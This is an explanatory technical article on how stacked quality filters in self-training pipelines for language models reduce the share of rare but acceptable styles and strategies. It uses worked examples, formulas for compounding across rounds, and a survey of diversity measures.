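# How stacked quality filters reduce the diversity of self-trained language models

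## How filtered self-training works and what diversity means in it

Self-training means training a language model on responses that it, or an earlier version of it, generated. A language model picks each word fragment at random according to a set of probabilities, so its answers to the same question vary, and some are better than others. Filters are software that tries to select the good answers, which then become training examples that nobody had to write. They may check that an answer is correct, that it has the expected layout, that it is not too long or repetitive, or that a second model rates it highly. Much of what filters discard is clearly bad, but some of it is only unusual, so a model trained on the remaining responses learns from a narrower set than was generated.

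### One round on one prompt

A round is one cycle of generating responses, filtering them and training on those that pass. Suppose the prompt asks for the sum of the first ten odd numbers, which is 100, and the model generates eight solutions. The pipeline has two checks. The final answer must be in a box, made with a typesetting command that lets a program find it, and the number in the box must be 100.

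| Solution | Approach | Answer | In a box? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Pair the ends: five pairs of 20 | 100 | Yes | Kept |
| 4 | Pair the ends, but count six pairs | 120 | Yes | Discarded |
| 5 | Add the numbers one by one | 100 | Yes | Kept |
| 6 | Add one by one, with a slip | 98 | Yes | Discarded |
| 7 | Use the rule that the first n odd numbers sum to n² | 100 | Yes | Kept |
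| 8 | Take the even numbers up to 20 from all numbers up to 20: 210 − 110 | 100 | No, in a closing sentence | Discarded |

Five solutions pass the filters, and the developer fine-tunes the model on them along with the responses that passed for thousands of other prompts. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples, raises the probability of the words in each example. Since probabilities sum to one, whatever is missing from the set tends to become less probable. The new model then generates the responses for the next round.

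Discarding solutions 4 and 6 does no harm. Solution 8 reached the right number by a route no other solution took, but it was rejected because it gave the answer in a sentence when the program required a box. Losing it on one prompt hardly matters. But if solutions by subtraction usually end in a sentence, the layout check will remove most of them across many prompts, even though it doesn't evaluate the method.

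Which solutions are kept depends on how strict the checker is. Costello, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Think, Prune, Train, Improve*, ran such a loop with ten solutions per problem. When they evaluated the resulting models on school mathematics, they required an exact match with the reference answer, including its formatting. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) describes a more lenient procedure, used for analysis rather than training. A program drops responses from which it can't extract an answer, but a language model rechecks apparent mismatches and accepts 0.5 where the reference has 1/2. Even under this procedure, solution 8 would be kept only if the program could extract a number from a sentence.

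Filtered self-training developed over about two years. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed a six-billion-parameter model a few worked examples, collected its written reasoning on a large set of problems, and fine-tuned it on the reasoning that ended in the right answer. They generated one solution per problem by taking the model's most likely next word at each step. When the solution was wrong, they gave the model the correct answer as a hint and asked again. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) sampled up to 100 solutions per problem in a single round. They called this rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which means sampling several responses per prompt, keeping those that pass a test, and fine-tuning on them. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) ran the cycle for several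 rounds on larger models, with 32 solutions for each mathematics problem and 64 for each programming problem. They called their method ReST-EM.

STaR and ReST-EM both restart fine-tuning from the original model every round, so any loss of diversity carries over only through the training data. Costello and colleagues instead continue training the latest model, whose weights already reflect earlier rounds of filtering. Two pipelines described as rejection sampling may also filter quite differently. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts it among the most widely used and least documented methods in its field and says it has no canonical implementation.

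### Thresholds, rankings and stacks

A threshold filter keeps every response that meets a fixed standard. If all eight solutions had reached 100 and boxed it, the filter would have kept all eight. The standard can also be a minimum score rather than a pass-or-fail check. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) sets a separate minimum for each type of task. A ranking filter keeps a fixed share of responses, such as the best-scoring quarter, so it would keep only two of the eight solutions even if all eight were flawless.

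Lambert works through an example with five prompts and four responses to each. A reward model, which predicts how good people would find a response, scores the responses between 0.2 and 0.9. Keeping the best response to each prompt leaves five responses, one per prompt. Keeping the five best overall takes two from the third prompt and none from the fifth. A threshold of 0.6 would keep eight. If training raised every score by 0.1, the threshold would keep twelve of the twenty, but both ranking methods would still keep five, because a ranking filter keeps the same share of responses even as the model improves.

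Pipelines often combine the two. *Minerva* (2026), a paper on models for analysing cyber threats, first requires a candidate response to get a perfect score from a correctness checker. The response must then pass tests that screen out leaked answers, repetition and reasoning under 100 characters, and score at least 0.5 on a small quality classifier. Only the highest-scoring remaining candidate enters the training set, so other responses that passed every check are discarded.

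In a filter stack, a response is kept only if it passes every filter. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes a short one. The developers sampled several responses per prompt from a partly trained model, kept only the correct ones, and removed reasoning with "mixed languages, long paragraphs, and code blocks" because the output was sometimes hard to read. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples. But a model that tests an idea by writing a few lines of code in the middle of its reasoning will tend to leave a code block behind, so excluding code blocks probably removes some of this problem-solving method as well as hard-to-read text.

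Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning*, give numbers for theirs. Their model rewrites its own solutions more briefly, and a rewrite must pass four gates:

- It ends naturally and is shorter than the original.
- It contains no phrase of reconsideration, such as "Wait" or "Actually".
- It has a correct boxed answer near the end and no wrong one earlier.
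- It stands on its own and does not repeat itself too much.

Of 3,200 rewrites, 2,296 passed every filter. Of the 904 rejects, 826 failed a structural check, 76 contained a banned phrase and two did not end naturally. Each reject was counted only under the first filter it failed, so the counts don't show how many rejects had a single fault.

That number would be useful because a stack can reject a response for its single worst feature. Give each feature a score $s_i$ and a cut-off $c_i$. The response survives only if $s_i \ge c_i$ for every $i$, so a high score on one feature can't make up for a failing score on another. A single weighted score instead combines the features and keeps the response if $\sum_i w_i s_i \ge c$. Suppose one response scores 1.0 for correctness, 0.9 for clarity and 0.3 for layout, and another scores 0.6 on all three. A stack with every cut-off at 0.5 rejects the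 first and keeps the second. A plain average with a cut-off of 0.7 does the reverse, since the first averages 0.73 and the second 0.6. Like the first response, Solution 8 is good except for one feature.

The same choice arises in reinforcement learning, where a model generates responses and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a reward for accuracy to a reward for format with equal weight, so a high score on one could offset a low score on the other. *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives multiple-choice responses a reward of one only if they are both correct and in the required format. Adding the rewards gives some credit to wrong answers in the right format. A pipeline can avoid that by requiring correctness and adding up the other rewards.

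### Style, strategy and where the variety sits

A response is acceptable if a competent person would accept it for the task, even if the filters reject it. Solution 8 is acceptable. Acceptable responses can differ in style or strategy. Style is a response's layout, length, tone, wording and sentence structure. Strategy is the approach it takes to the task, such as the algorithm, the proof method or the plot of a story. Solutions 1 to 3 use the same strategy but could still differ in every sentence.

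Yuan and colleagues separated differences in calculation from differences in wording. For each problem, they kept one correct solution per distinct list of equations, so each calculation remained in only one wording. From 100 samples per problem, a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model produced an average of 53.3 correct solutions but only 5.25 distinct equation lists. The number of distinct strategies is probably even lower, because the method counts 3 + 4 = 7 and 4 + 3 = 7 as different. Training on all the correct solutions, including duplicates, gave about the same accuracy as training on the distinct ones, so the extra wordings added little for this task.

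Some filters act on strategy directly. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), a paper on language agents, filters out answers to questions that need several steps of lookup if the agent called a tool fewer than twice, even when the answer is correct.

Variety and quality are separate, and one can fall while the other rises. The 33-billion-parameter model that Yuan and colleagues tested gave 88.7 correct solutions per problem, far more than the small model, but only 2.78 distinct equation lists. Fine-tuning on self-generated solutions raised the small model's accuracy on school word problems from 35.9% to 41.7%, while the large model's stayed at about 54.5%. Yuan and colleagues attribute the large model's lack of improvement to the lack of diverse solutions, but it also started from a much higher score, so the comparison does not isolate variety as the cause. Sampling from the large model with more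 randomness raised the number of distinct lists to 4.77 and lowered the number of correct solutions to 82.4. Model collapse, the decay that can follow repeated training on generated data, eventually reduces quality as well as variety.

Variety can occur among the solutions to a single problem or across the whole training set. Suppose half the solutions in a set use algebra and half use diagrams. Every problem might have some of each, or half the problems might have only algebraic solutions and the other half only diagrams. The overall shares are identical, but in the second case the model never trains on two approaches to the same problem. Conversely, a set can contain ten different arguments for every problem and use the same numbered-step layout throughout.

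Keeping only the best response per prompt removes all variety among the training responses to that prompt but keeps every prompt. A correctness filter leaves few training examples for hard prompts, since few responses to them pass. Singh and colleagues kept at most ten solutions per problem so that easy problems would not fill the training set.

### Why a developer wants responses that differ

The most direct reason to care about diversity is repeated sampling. When a program can check answers, a developer can draw many responses and use any that passes. The standard measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses to a problem is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, its pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. Suppose one model solves every problem half the time, while another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest.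 Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but at k = 10 the first reaches 99.9% and the second is still at 50%. Singh and colleagues used pass@k to check for narrowing after ReST-EM and found that it had risen for every k they tested. However, pass@k measures variety only indirectly, because a model that solves every problem by the same method still gets a perfect score.

Later reinforcement learning also needs responses that differ in reward. For DeepSeek-R1, the developers sampled 16 responses to each question and computed the training signal for each one as its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If all 16 earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question. *Turing LLM Post-Training* similarly keeps only the fine-tuning prompts on which the current model succeeds at least twice and fails at least twice. A change of wording alone may not affect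 the reward. A change of strategy can, but reinforcement learning cannot strengthen a strategy that the model no longer samples.

In open-ended writing, variety is part of what the user asked for. Someone who requests five openings for a story has no use for the same opening worded five ways. There is also no answer key for checking which opening is correct.

Some narrowing is intended. Filters are meant to remove errors, and developers may also want a consistent style. DeepSeek's developers rewarded their model for keeping its reasoning in one language because people found that easier to read, even though their own tests showed that it slightly reduced performance. So the share of responses that a pipeline discards is a poor measure of harm. In the odd-number example, the checks discarded three responses in eight, but two of those were wrong. The unintended loss was one acceptable response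 in six, which also removed one of the four strategies that had led to the right answer.

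## Calculating how a filter stack changes the share of a rare style

In a pool of thousands of responses, a loss like that of the subtraction solution appears as a fall in a style's share. Calculating the fall requires only each style's share of the acceptable responses before filtering and its pass rate, which is the share of its responses that a filter keeps. The same calculation works for strategies.

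### The reweighting rule

Take 1,000 acceptable responses, 900 in a common style and 100 in a rare one, and a filter that passes 95% of the first and 80% of the second. It leaves 855 common responses and 80 rare ones, so the rare share falls from 10% to 80 in 935, or 8.6%. In general, a style with share $s_i$ and pass rate $r_i$ has this share of the survivors:

$$s_i' = \frac{s_i\, r_i}{\sum_j s_j\, r_j}$$

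The denominator, the pass rate of the whole pool, is the same for every style, so a style's share after filtering is proportional to its original share times its pass rate. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) use the same rule in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, with individual programs in place of styles.

Dividing the formula for the rare style by the formula for the common one cancels the denominator:

$$\frac{s_{\text{rare}}'}{s_{\text{common}}'} = \frac{s_{\text{rare}}}{s_{\text{common}}} \times \frac{r_{\text{rare}}}{r_{\text{common}}}$$

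The change in the rare style's share therefore depends only on the ratio of the two styles' pass rates, not on how strict the filter is overall. A filter that deletes 90% of responses at random passes 10% of each style, so the rare share stays at its original 10%, apart from chance. A filter that passes 99% of the common style and 50% of the rare one keeps 94% of the pool but cuts the rare share to 5.3%. A developer can't detect this loss from the overall pass rate alone.

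In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) train simple linear classifiers on data pruned either at random or by keeping the hardest examples. The two methods can produce different test errors even when they keep the same fraction of the data. The paper measures accuracy rather than diversity, but there too the fraction of data removed doesn't determine the effect.

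The calculation covers only acceptable responses because a filter is supposed to remove the others. Suppose a model solves a hard problem 5% of the time. A perfect correctness checker discards 95% of its responses but passes every correct one, so each style's share of the correct responses stays the same. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) define an ideal training target with this property by removing the incorrect answers from the original model's distribution and keeping the relative probabilities of the correct ones. Of all distributions that contain only correct answers, this is the closest to the original model. Real checkers depart from this ideal when they reject correct answers for their layout.

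A filter can also change a style's overall share while treating every style alike on each prompt. Suppose a pool has 1,000 acceptable proofs for easy problems and 1,000 for hard ones, and proofs by contradiction make up 5% of the first group and 25% of the second, or 15% overall. A length limit passes all the easy proofs and 40% of the hard ones, regardless of method. The remaining 1,400 proofs include 50 easy and 100 hard proofs by contradiction, or 10.7%. The share falls because contradiction is more common on the hard problems, where proofs are longer.

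Large differences in pass rate occur in practice, at least in filters for web pages. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, grouped websites by how their owners described themselves and ran ten common filters on a page from each site. One filter, the rule set from the Gopher language model, checks length, repetition, symbols and the presence of common English words. It removed 19% of pages from legal sites and 47% from sites about women's fashion. If the two groups had started equal in size, the fashion pages would have made up 40% of the pages left.

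The same rules removed 25.9% of pages by individuals and 28.3% of pages by organisations. Individuals owned about a quarter of the sites, and the reweighting rule gives them a share of only 25.6% after filtering. One filter can therefore barely change the balance between some groups while greatly changing it between others, so an auditor has to choose the groups before calculating anything. These pages are not model responses. Lucy and colleagues also did not restrict the count to acceptable pages, so some of the gap between law and fashion may reflect pages that were worth removing.

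### Four filters in one round

For a stack, the pass rate in the formula has to be that of all its filters together. If the filters are independent within each style, meaning that a response which passes one is no more or less likely to pass another, the stack's pass rate is the product of the separate ones:

$$r_{\text{stack}} = r_1 \times r_2 \times \dots \times r_m$$

Suppose each of four independent filters passes 95% of the common style and 80% of the rare one. The stack then passes $0.95^4 = 81.5\%$ of the common style and $0.80^4 = 41.0\%$ of the rare one. For 100,000 acceptable responses, the counts are as follows.

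| Stage | Common style | Rare style | Total | Rare share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10.0% |
| After filter 1 | 85,500 | 8,000 | 93,500 | 8.6% |
| After filter 2 | 81,225 | 6,400 | 87,625 | 7.3% |
| After filter 3 | 77,164 | 5,120 | 82,284 | 6.2% |
| After filter 4 | 73,306 | 4,096 | 77,402 | 5.3% |

About 77% of the acceptable responses survive, but the rare share falls by nearly half. Each filter looks harmless alone because it would pass 93.5% of the original pool and lower the rare share by less than 1.5 percentage points. The order of the filters doesn't affect the result, but it does affect which filter rejects a response that would have failed several.

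### Whether the loss repeats

The developer now fine-tunes the model on the survivors and starts round two. If the new model reproduces the style shares of its training set, and the pass rates stay the same, the stack multiplies the ratio of rare to common by the same factor again. After $t$ rounds with $m$ filters, the ratio is

$$\frac{s_{\text{rare}}}{s_{\text{common}}} = \frac{1}{9} \times \left(\frac{0.80}{0.95}\right)^{mt}$$

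The numbers of filters and rounds matter only through their product $mt$, so four such filters have the same effect in one round as one filter has in four rounds. Each filter multiplies the ratio by 0.842, so four of them roughly halve it. After five rounds, the rare share falls to 0.4% with the full stack and 4.5% with a single filter.

This compounding assumes that the retrained model fails the filters at the same rates in every round. If the new model instead reproduced the surviving responses exactly, it would generate only responses that pass. A fixed pass-or-fail stack would then reject nothing in round two, and the rare share would stay at 5.3% from then on. The same stack can therefore cause a one-time loss or a continuing one, depending on how often the retrained model generates responses that fail. The table adds an intermediate case in which every failure rate halves each round,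 so the rare style fails each filter 20% of the time in round one, 10% in round two and 5% in round three.

| Rare share after round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four filters, no failures after round 1 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Four filters, failure rates halve each round | 5.3% | 3.9% | 3.4% | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| Four filters, pass rates stay fixed | 5.3% | 2.7% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
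| One filter, pass rates stay fixed | 8.6% | 7.3% | 6.2% | 5.3% | 4.5% |

In the intermediate case the share levels off at about 2.9%. A developer can tell which row is closest by recording each style's pass rate in every round. If the rates climb towards 100%, most of the decline in the rare style's share has already happened, but if they stay flat, the decline will continue.

Failures do seem to reappear after filtering. Song and colleagues fine-tuned a code model with 1.5 billion parameters for five rounds on its own programs, keeping only those that compiled. In round five, the compiler check still rejected about 10% of the new programs. This figure doesn't measure lost styles, because a program that doesn't compile is not an acceptable response. But it does show that a model trained only on programs that pass a filter can still generate programs that fail it.

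The mathematics of fine-tuning makes this less surprising. Kruszewski and colleagues point out that rejection-sampling fine-tuning minimises the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution $\pi$ is from the target distribution $p$:

$$D(p \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

Here the target $p$ is the distribution of survivors. Each term is weighted by $p(y)$, which is zero for a failing response, so failing responses affect the divergence only by taking probability away from survivors. If a model has the survivors in the right proportions but gives 10% of its probability to failures, its divergence is $\log(1/0.9)$, or about 0.1. If it never produces the rare style, $\pi(y)$ is zero where $p(y)$ is not, and the divergence is infinite. The objective therefore penalises dropping a style far more heavily than continuing to fail. This matches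 the compounding calculation, which assumes that the model learns the style shares while still generating failures.

Kruszewski and colleagues argue that the usual form of reinforcement learning minimises the divergence in the reverse direction, which penalises a model only slightly for missing parts of the target. The model can lose diversity this way even when the filter is neutral, and the reweighting rule does not account for that loss.

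Training may also move the model only part of the way towards the mix of styles that passes the filters. If one round covered half the distance, the rare style's share after round one would be 7.6% rather than 5.3%. Sampling drift, the random change that comes from training on a finite sample, could instead make the loss larger. A share of 0.4% is about four examples in a training set of 1,000, few enough for drift to remove the style altogether.

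### Ranking filters continue to cut

A ranking filter discards a fixed fraction of responses every round, so a model keeps losing variety even if it copies the survivors perfectly. *Faster WIND* (2024), a paper on speeding up this kind of training, shows that $T$ rounds of keeping the best of $n$ responses are exactly equivalent to one round of keeping the best of $n^T$ responses from the original model, if the model reproduces the winners perfectly each round. For example, five rounds of best-of-four are equivalent to one round of best-of-1,024.

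To see what this does to a rare style, give the common style scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the rare style, again 10% of the pool, scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.9. The rare style is nearly as good but never reaches the top. A rare response can win only if none of the $n$ responses scores above 0.9, which has probability $0.91^n$. When that happens, the winner is rare with probability 0.1/0.91, or 11%. The rare share of the winners is therefore

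$$\frac{0.1}{0.91} \times 0.91^n$$

For best-of-four, this gives the rare style a share of 7.5% after one round, 2.4% after two (equivalent to best-of-16), and 0.03% after three (equivalent to best-of-64). The loss accelerates because each round shifts selection further into the range of scores that the rare style cannot reach. A threshold filter set at 0.5 would have lowered the share to 9.0% in round one, and with perfect copying it would have stayed there.

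Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, prove what happens over repeated rounds of a softer kind of ranking. In their model, inspired by image generators that offer several pictures at once, a user picks one of $K$ samples with probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where $r(x)$ is the reward of sample $x$, and the next model trains on the picks. When $K$ is large, each round multiplies a sample's probability by $e^{r(x)}$ and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. This is the reweighting rule with $e^{r(x)}$ in place of the pass rate. A sample whose reward is 0.1 lower than a rival's loses about 10% relative to that rival in one round and 63% in ten.

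In the long run, only samples with the highest reward remain, and they keep the relative proportions they had at the start. Two styles that tie for the highest reward can coexist indefinitely, while a style with a slightly lower reward disappears. The proof assumes unlimited data, a model able to represent any distribution, and an original model that sometimes produces top-reward samples. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) lets preferences differ between people and reaches the same limit when those preferences are identical.

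The theorem also covers the one-time case. If the reward has only two values, pass and fail, every passing response ties for the highest reward. In the four-filter example, the limit of the rare share is then 5.3%, exactly what the stack leaves after one round. A pass-or-fail standard therefore sets a minimum for the rare share, provided that the model can learn to meet the standard. Finely graded scores remove this minimum because few responses tie.

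### When filters reject the same responses

Multiplying pass rates is only right for independent filters. For two filters with pass rates $r_1$ and $r_2$ within a style, the share that passes both is

$$r_{12} = r_1 r_2 + c$$

where $c$ is the covariance, which is positive if the filters tend to reject the same responses and negative if they tend to reject different ones. A length limit and a repetition check, for instance, may both reject a response that restates its argument three times. The second filter then removes little that the first had not already removed.

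In the four-filter example, the separate pass rates of 95% and 80% are compatible with quite different outcomes.

| Rejections by the four filters | Common style passing all | Rare style passing all | Rare share after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the same responses | 95% | 80% | 8.6% |
| Independent | 81.5% | 41.0% | 5.3% |
| All on different responses | 80% | 20% | 2.7% |

If all four filters reject the same responses, they remove no more than one filter would. If they reject entirely different responses, the four losses of 20% add up, and only a fifth of the rare style survives. The overlap can also differ between styles. If the filters reject the same rare responses but different common ones, both styles pass at 80% and the rare share stays at 10%. If they reject different rare responses but the same common ones, the rare share falls to 2.3%. An auditor therefore can't tell from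 the separate pass rates alone whether this stack preserves the rare style's share or removes three-quarters of it.

The fraction of a style's responses that pass the whole stack always exactly equals the first filter's pass rate for that style, times the second filter's pass rate among the responses that passed the first, and so on. A log that records only the first filter each response failed, like the counts Yin and colleagues published, is enough to calculate this product if the responses are labelled by style.

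Correlations between filters can mislead when calculated over the whole pool, because bad responses tend to fail every filter. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which builds training sets from several filtered web collections, relies on a similar pattern. It assumes that each collection's decisions to keep a document track a hidden quality variable, and so treats survival in several collections as stronger evidence of quality. Among acceptable responses, much of the difference in quality that makes filters agree is gone. For example, if half the responses in a pool are garbage that fails both of two filters, and acceptable responses pass each filter 80% of the time, independently, then each filter passes 40% of the pool. Both filters pass 32%, twice the 16% that multiplication predicts. The filters therefore look strongly correlated over the whole pool, but they are independent among acceptable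 responses, so their pass rates for those responses can be multiplied.

Two filters can favor the same kinds of text but reject different individual texts. Lucy and colleagues correlated the average scores that different filters gave to each topic. Four language-identification systems agreed closely, with a mean correlation of 0.87. Two quality filters based on Wikipedia, one a classifier and the other a measure of how predictable the text is, had a correlation of only 0.38. Even a high correlation shows only that the same topics score low on each filter. If the filters reject different pages within those topics, the losses compound. Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately and left stacks to future work, so their data do not show how much the rejected pages overlap.

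When filters reject different kinds of text, their effects on any two styles can cancel. If one filter passes 95% of one style and 80% of another, and a second, independent filter does the reverse, the two styles' relative shares don't change. But conventional responses may pass every filter, while each unusual style has a feature that one of the filters penalises. Suppose 60% of acceptable responses are conventional, and four unusual styles have 10% each. If each of four filters rejects 80% of a different unusual style and nothing else, every filter passes 92% of the original pool, and the combined share of the unusual styles falls from 40% to 11.8%. If all four filters rejected the same 80% of a single unusual style, the combined share would fall only to 34.8%.

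Filters meant to measure the same thing can favor mostly different sources. *Nemotron-CC* (2024), a paper on a large web dataset, compares two classifiers of document quality, one trained to score educational value and the other informativeness. Of the 1,000 web domains that each ranked highest, only 368 were on both lists. The dataset's developers combined classifiers to admit more documents. A stack that required domains to be on both lists would keep 368 of the 1,632 that appear on at least one.

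## Measuring diversity before and after each filter

To calculate a style's pass rate, someone has to sort responses by style, which is slow. Automatic measures of diversity can cover every response, but each detects only some kinds of difference. Here are four correct ways to add the first ten odd numbers.

| Solution | Text |
|---|---|
| A | Pair the ends. Each pair makes 20, so the sum is 5 × 20 = 100. |
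| B | Match smallest with largest five times, getting 20 every time: 5 × 20 = 100. |
| C | The ten numbers average 10, so the sum is 10 × 10 = 100. |
| D | The ten numbers build a square of side 10, so the sum is 10 × 10 = 100. |

A and B use the same strategy in different words. C and D share most of their words, but C's strategy is to multiply the average by the number of terms, while D's is to lay out 1, 3, 5 and so on as L-shaped rows of dots that grow into a square.

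### Wording

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. The simplest measure of wording is the share of n-grams in a set of responses that are different from each other:

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

If numbers and symbols count as words, A and B together contain 29 two-word sequences, of which 25 (86%) are different. C and D contain 30, of which 19 (63%) are different. An auditor using this score to look for variety in strategy would wrongly choose A and B. *Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2024), a study of repeated self-training, averages the measure over sequences of one to five words.

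Self-BLEU measures overlap between responses instead. BLEU is a translation score based on how many of a text's n-grams also appear in reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each response against all the others and takes the average, so a high value means the responses share much of their wording. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) therefore reports one minus Self-BLEU as diversity. If we count only two-word sequences, 11 of the 13 in C also appear in D, while 4 of the 15 in A appear in B.

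Comparing every response with every other is slow for a large training set. Compressing the text is faster, and it measures diversity because repetitive text shrinks more than varied text. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (Shaib, Barrow and colleagues, 2024) found that compression captures similar information to the slower overlap scores. The paper recommends reporting the compression ratio, the repetition of long n-grams, and Self-BLEU, because these three measures correlate little with one another.

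Length distorts n-gram scores because longer texts reuse more words. If a program picks words at random from a vocabulary of 1,000, a 100-word text will contain about 95 different words (95%), but a 1,000-word text will contain about 632 (63%). A length limit that discards long responses can therefore raise the distinct-n score even if it removes the most unusual writing. An auditor can avoid this by cutting all responses to the same number of words, or by dividing the number of different n-grams by the number expected at that length.

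### Meaning

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The usual measure of diversity is the mean distance over all pairs of responses, where the distance is one minus the cosine similarity:

$$\text{mean distance} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)\right)$$

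The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) introduced in *The Vendi Score*, estimates how many different items a set effectively contains. It starts with a table $K$ of the similarities between all $n$ responses. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$ sum to one and behave like the shares of separate groups, and the score is the exponential of their entropy:

$$\text{Vendi score} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

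The Vendi score of $n$ responses is 1 if they are all identical and $n$ if no two have anything in common. Suppose a large set contains 50 equally common groups of responses, identical within each group and completely dissimilar between groups. The Vendi score is 50 and the mean distance is about 0.98. If filters remove 40 of the groups, the Vendi score falls to 10, but the mean distance only falls to about 0.90.

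Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 such measures in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They varied one property of a dataset at a time and checked whether each measure moved in the right direction. The properties were the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread across them, and how different the categories were. Several measures outperformed mean distance, the most widely used, on all three properties. Graph Entropy, which builds a network from the embeddings, performed best overall. The text in this benchmark varied by Wikipedia topic, so the ranking may not hold for styles or strategies.

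A single score for the whole set can also make the loss of a rare style look small. The four filters in the earlier example cut a rare style from 10% to 5.3% of acceptable responses. Even if the embeddings separated the two styles perfectly, the Vendi score would fall only from 1.38 to 1.23.

In practice, embeddings don't separate styles or strategies nearly that well. In *Reasoning Path Divergence*, Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025) picked, for each problem, the two solutions with the most distant embeddings. These pairs used different strategies only 40% of the time, compared with 27% for random pairs.

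### Form separately from content

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether embeddings match human judgements of similarity. Eight people rated 90 pairs of responses to open-ended prompts, with three people rating each pair. They rated overall similarity first, then meaning and form separately a day later. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.42 with the ratings of meaning and 0.14 with the ratings of form, and the latter was not statistically significant. Simpler features predicted the ratings of form better. Whether both responses used lists had a correlation of 0.59 with those ratings, and similarity in length had a correlation of 0.41.

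In one pair, both responses explained what a linear graph is. One was long, with headings and formal notation, and the other was short, with a plain list. Their embedding similarity was 0.85, but the raters gave them only 3 out of 5 for similarity of meaning and 1 out of 5 for form. The definitions also conflicted. The long response correctly gave each end point one connection, while the short one required every point to have two, which contradicted its own example.

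Matching the responses sentence by sentence with the same embedding model raised the correlation with meaning to 0.61. But the raters agreed much less about meaning than about form, so the size of this improvement is uncertain.

Qiu and colleagues then applied 25 measures to 18 models, covering content, vocabulary, grammar, layout and presentation. For each measure, they compared the average distance between responses from the same model, from different models, and from random pairs:

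$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{between models}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{within model}}}$$

A value of 1 means two models differ no more than two responses from one model do, and 0 means they differ as much as random pairs. The value was 0.91 for embedding similarity, which suggests the models are almost interchangeable, but it was 0.12 for stock opening phrases, such as "Sure!", and 0.10 for stock closing phrases. The models made similar points but presented them differently.

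The variety among a single model's responses matters most for self-training, since the pipeline samples repeatedly from one model. Qiu and colleagues compared 15 models released from 2024 to 2026 and found that responses from the same model were more alike in newer models on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. Responses from different models became less alike on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly. The models also differed in size and design, so the cause of these changes is unclear.

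An auditor can apply the same approach to the features that a filter is likely to affect. For example, if 30% of acceptable responses use a list, two random responses differ in whether they use one $2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 42\%$ of the time. If only 10% of the responses that pass the filter use a list, two of them chosen at random differ 18% of the time. Embedding similarity would barely reflect this loss, because its correlation with shared use of lists was only 0.14.

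### Strategy

For mathematics, Wu and colleagues calculate the proportion of equations that are unique, a measure similar to Yuan and colleagues' count of equation lists. A and B correctly count as one calculation, since both contain only 5 × 20 = 100. C and D also count as one, because both contain only 10 × 10 = 100, even though their strategies differ.

An auditor can compare programs by what they do or by how they are built. Running two programs on the same inputs shows whether they behave differently, but it can't distinguish two sorting algorithms, because both return the same sorted list. To tell them apart, the auditor has to compare the structure of the code, after standardising variable names so that renaming doesn't count as a difference. Even then, some structural differences don't reflect different algorithms, because a programmer can rearrange code without changing the algorithm.

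On some tasks, distinct solutions can be counted exactly. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which the program that checks an answer also identifies which solution it is. In two of the benchmark's five task types, the solutions are different routes to the same answer, while in graph colouring, where neighbouring points must have different colours, they are different valid answers.

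Even with exact labels, counting the different correct solutions in a fixed number of samples is misleading, because a more accurate model produces more correct samples to count. If a model is correct with probability $P$, and a share $q_c$ of its correct answers use solution $c$, the expected number of different correct solutions in $K$ samples is

$$\text{distinct@}K = \sum_c \left[1 - (1 - P q_c)^K\right]$$

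d'Aliberti and colleagues therefore propose the probability that two correct answers use different solutions:

$$\text{PCMD} = 1 - \sum_c q_c^2$$

PCMD stands for pairwise correct-mode diversity. Suppose a problem has two strategies and training makes the model more accurate but less balanced.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a sample is correct | 20% | 90% |
| Split of correct answers between strategies | 50/50 | 90/10 |
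| pass@8 | 83% | Almost 100% |
| Expected different strategies in 8 samples | 1.14 | 1.53 |
| PCMD | 0.50 | 0.18 |

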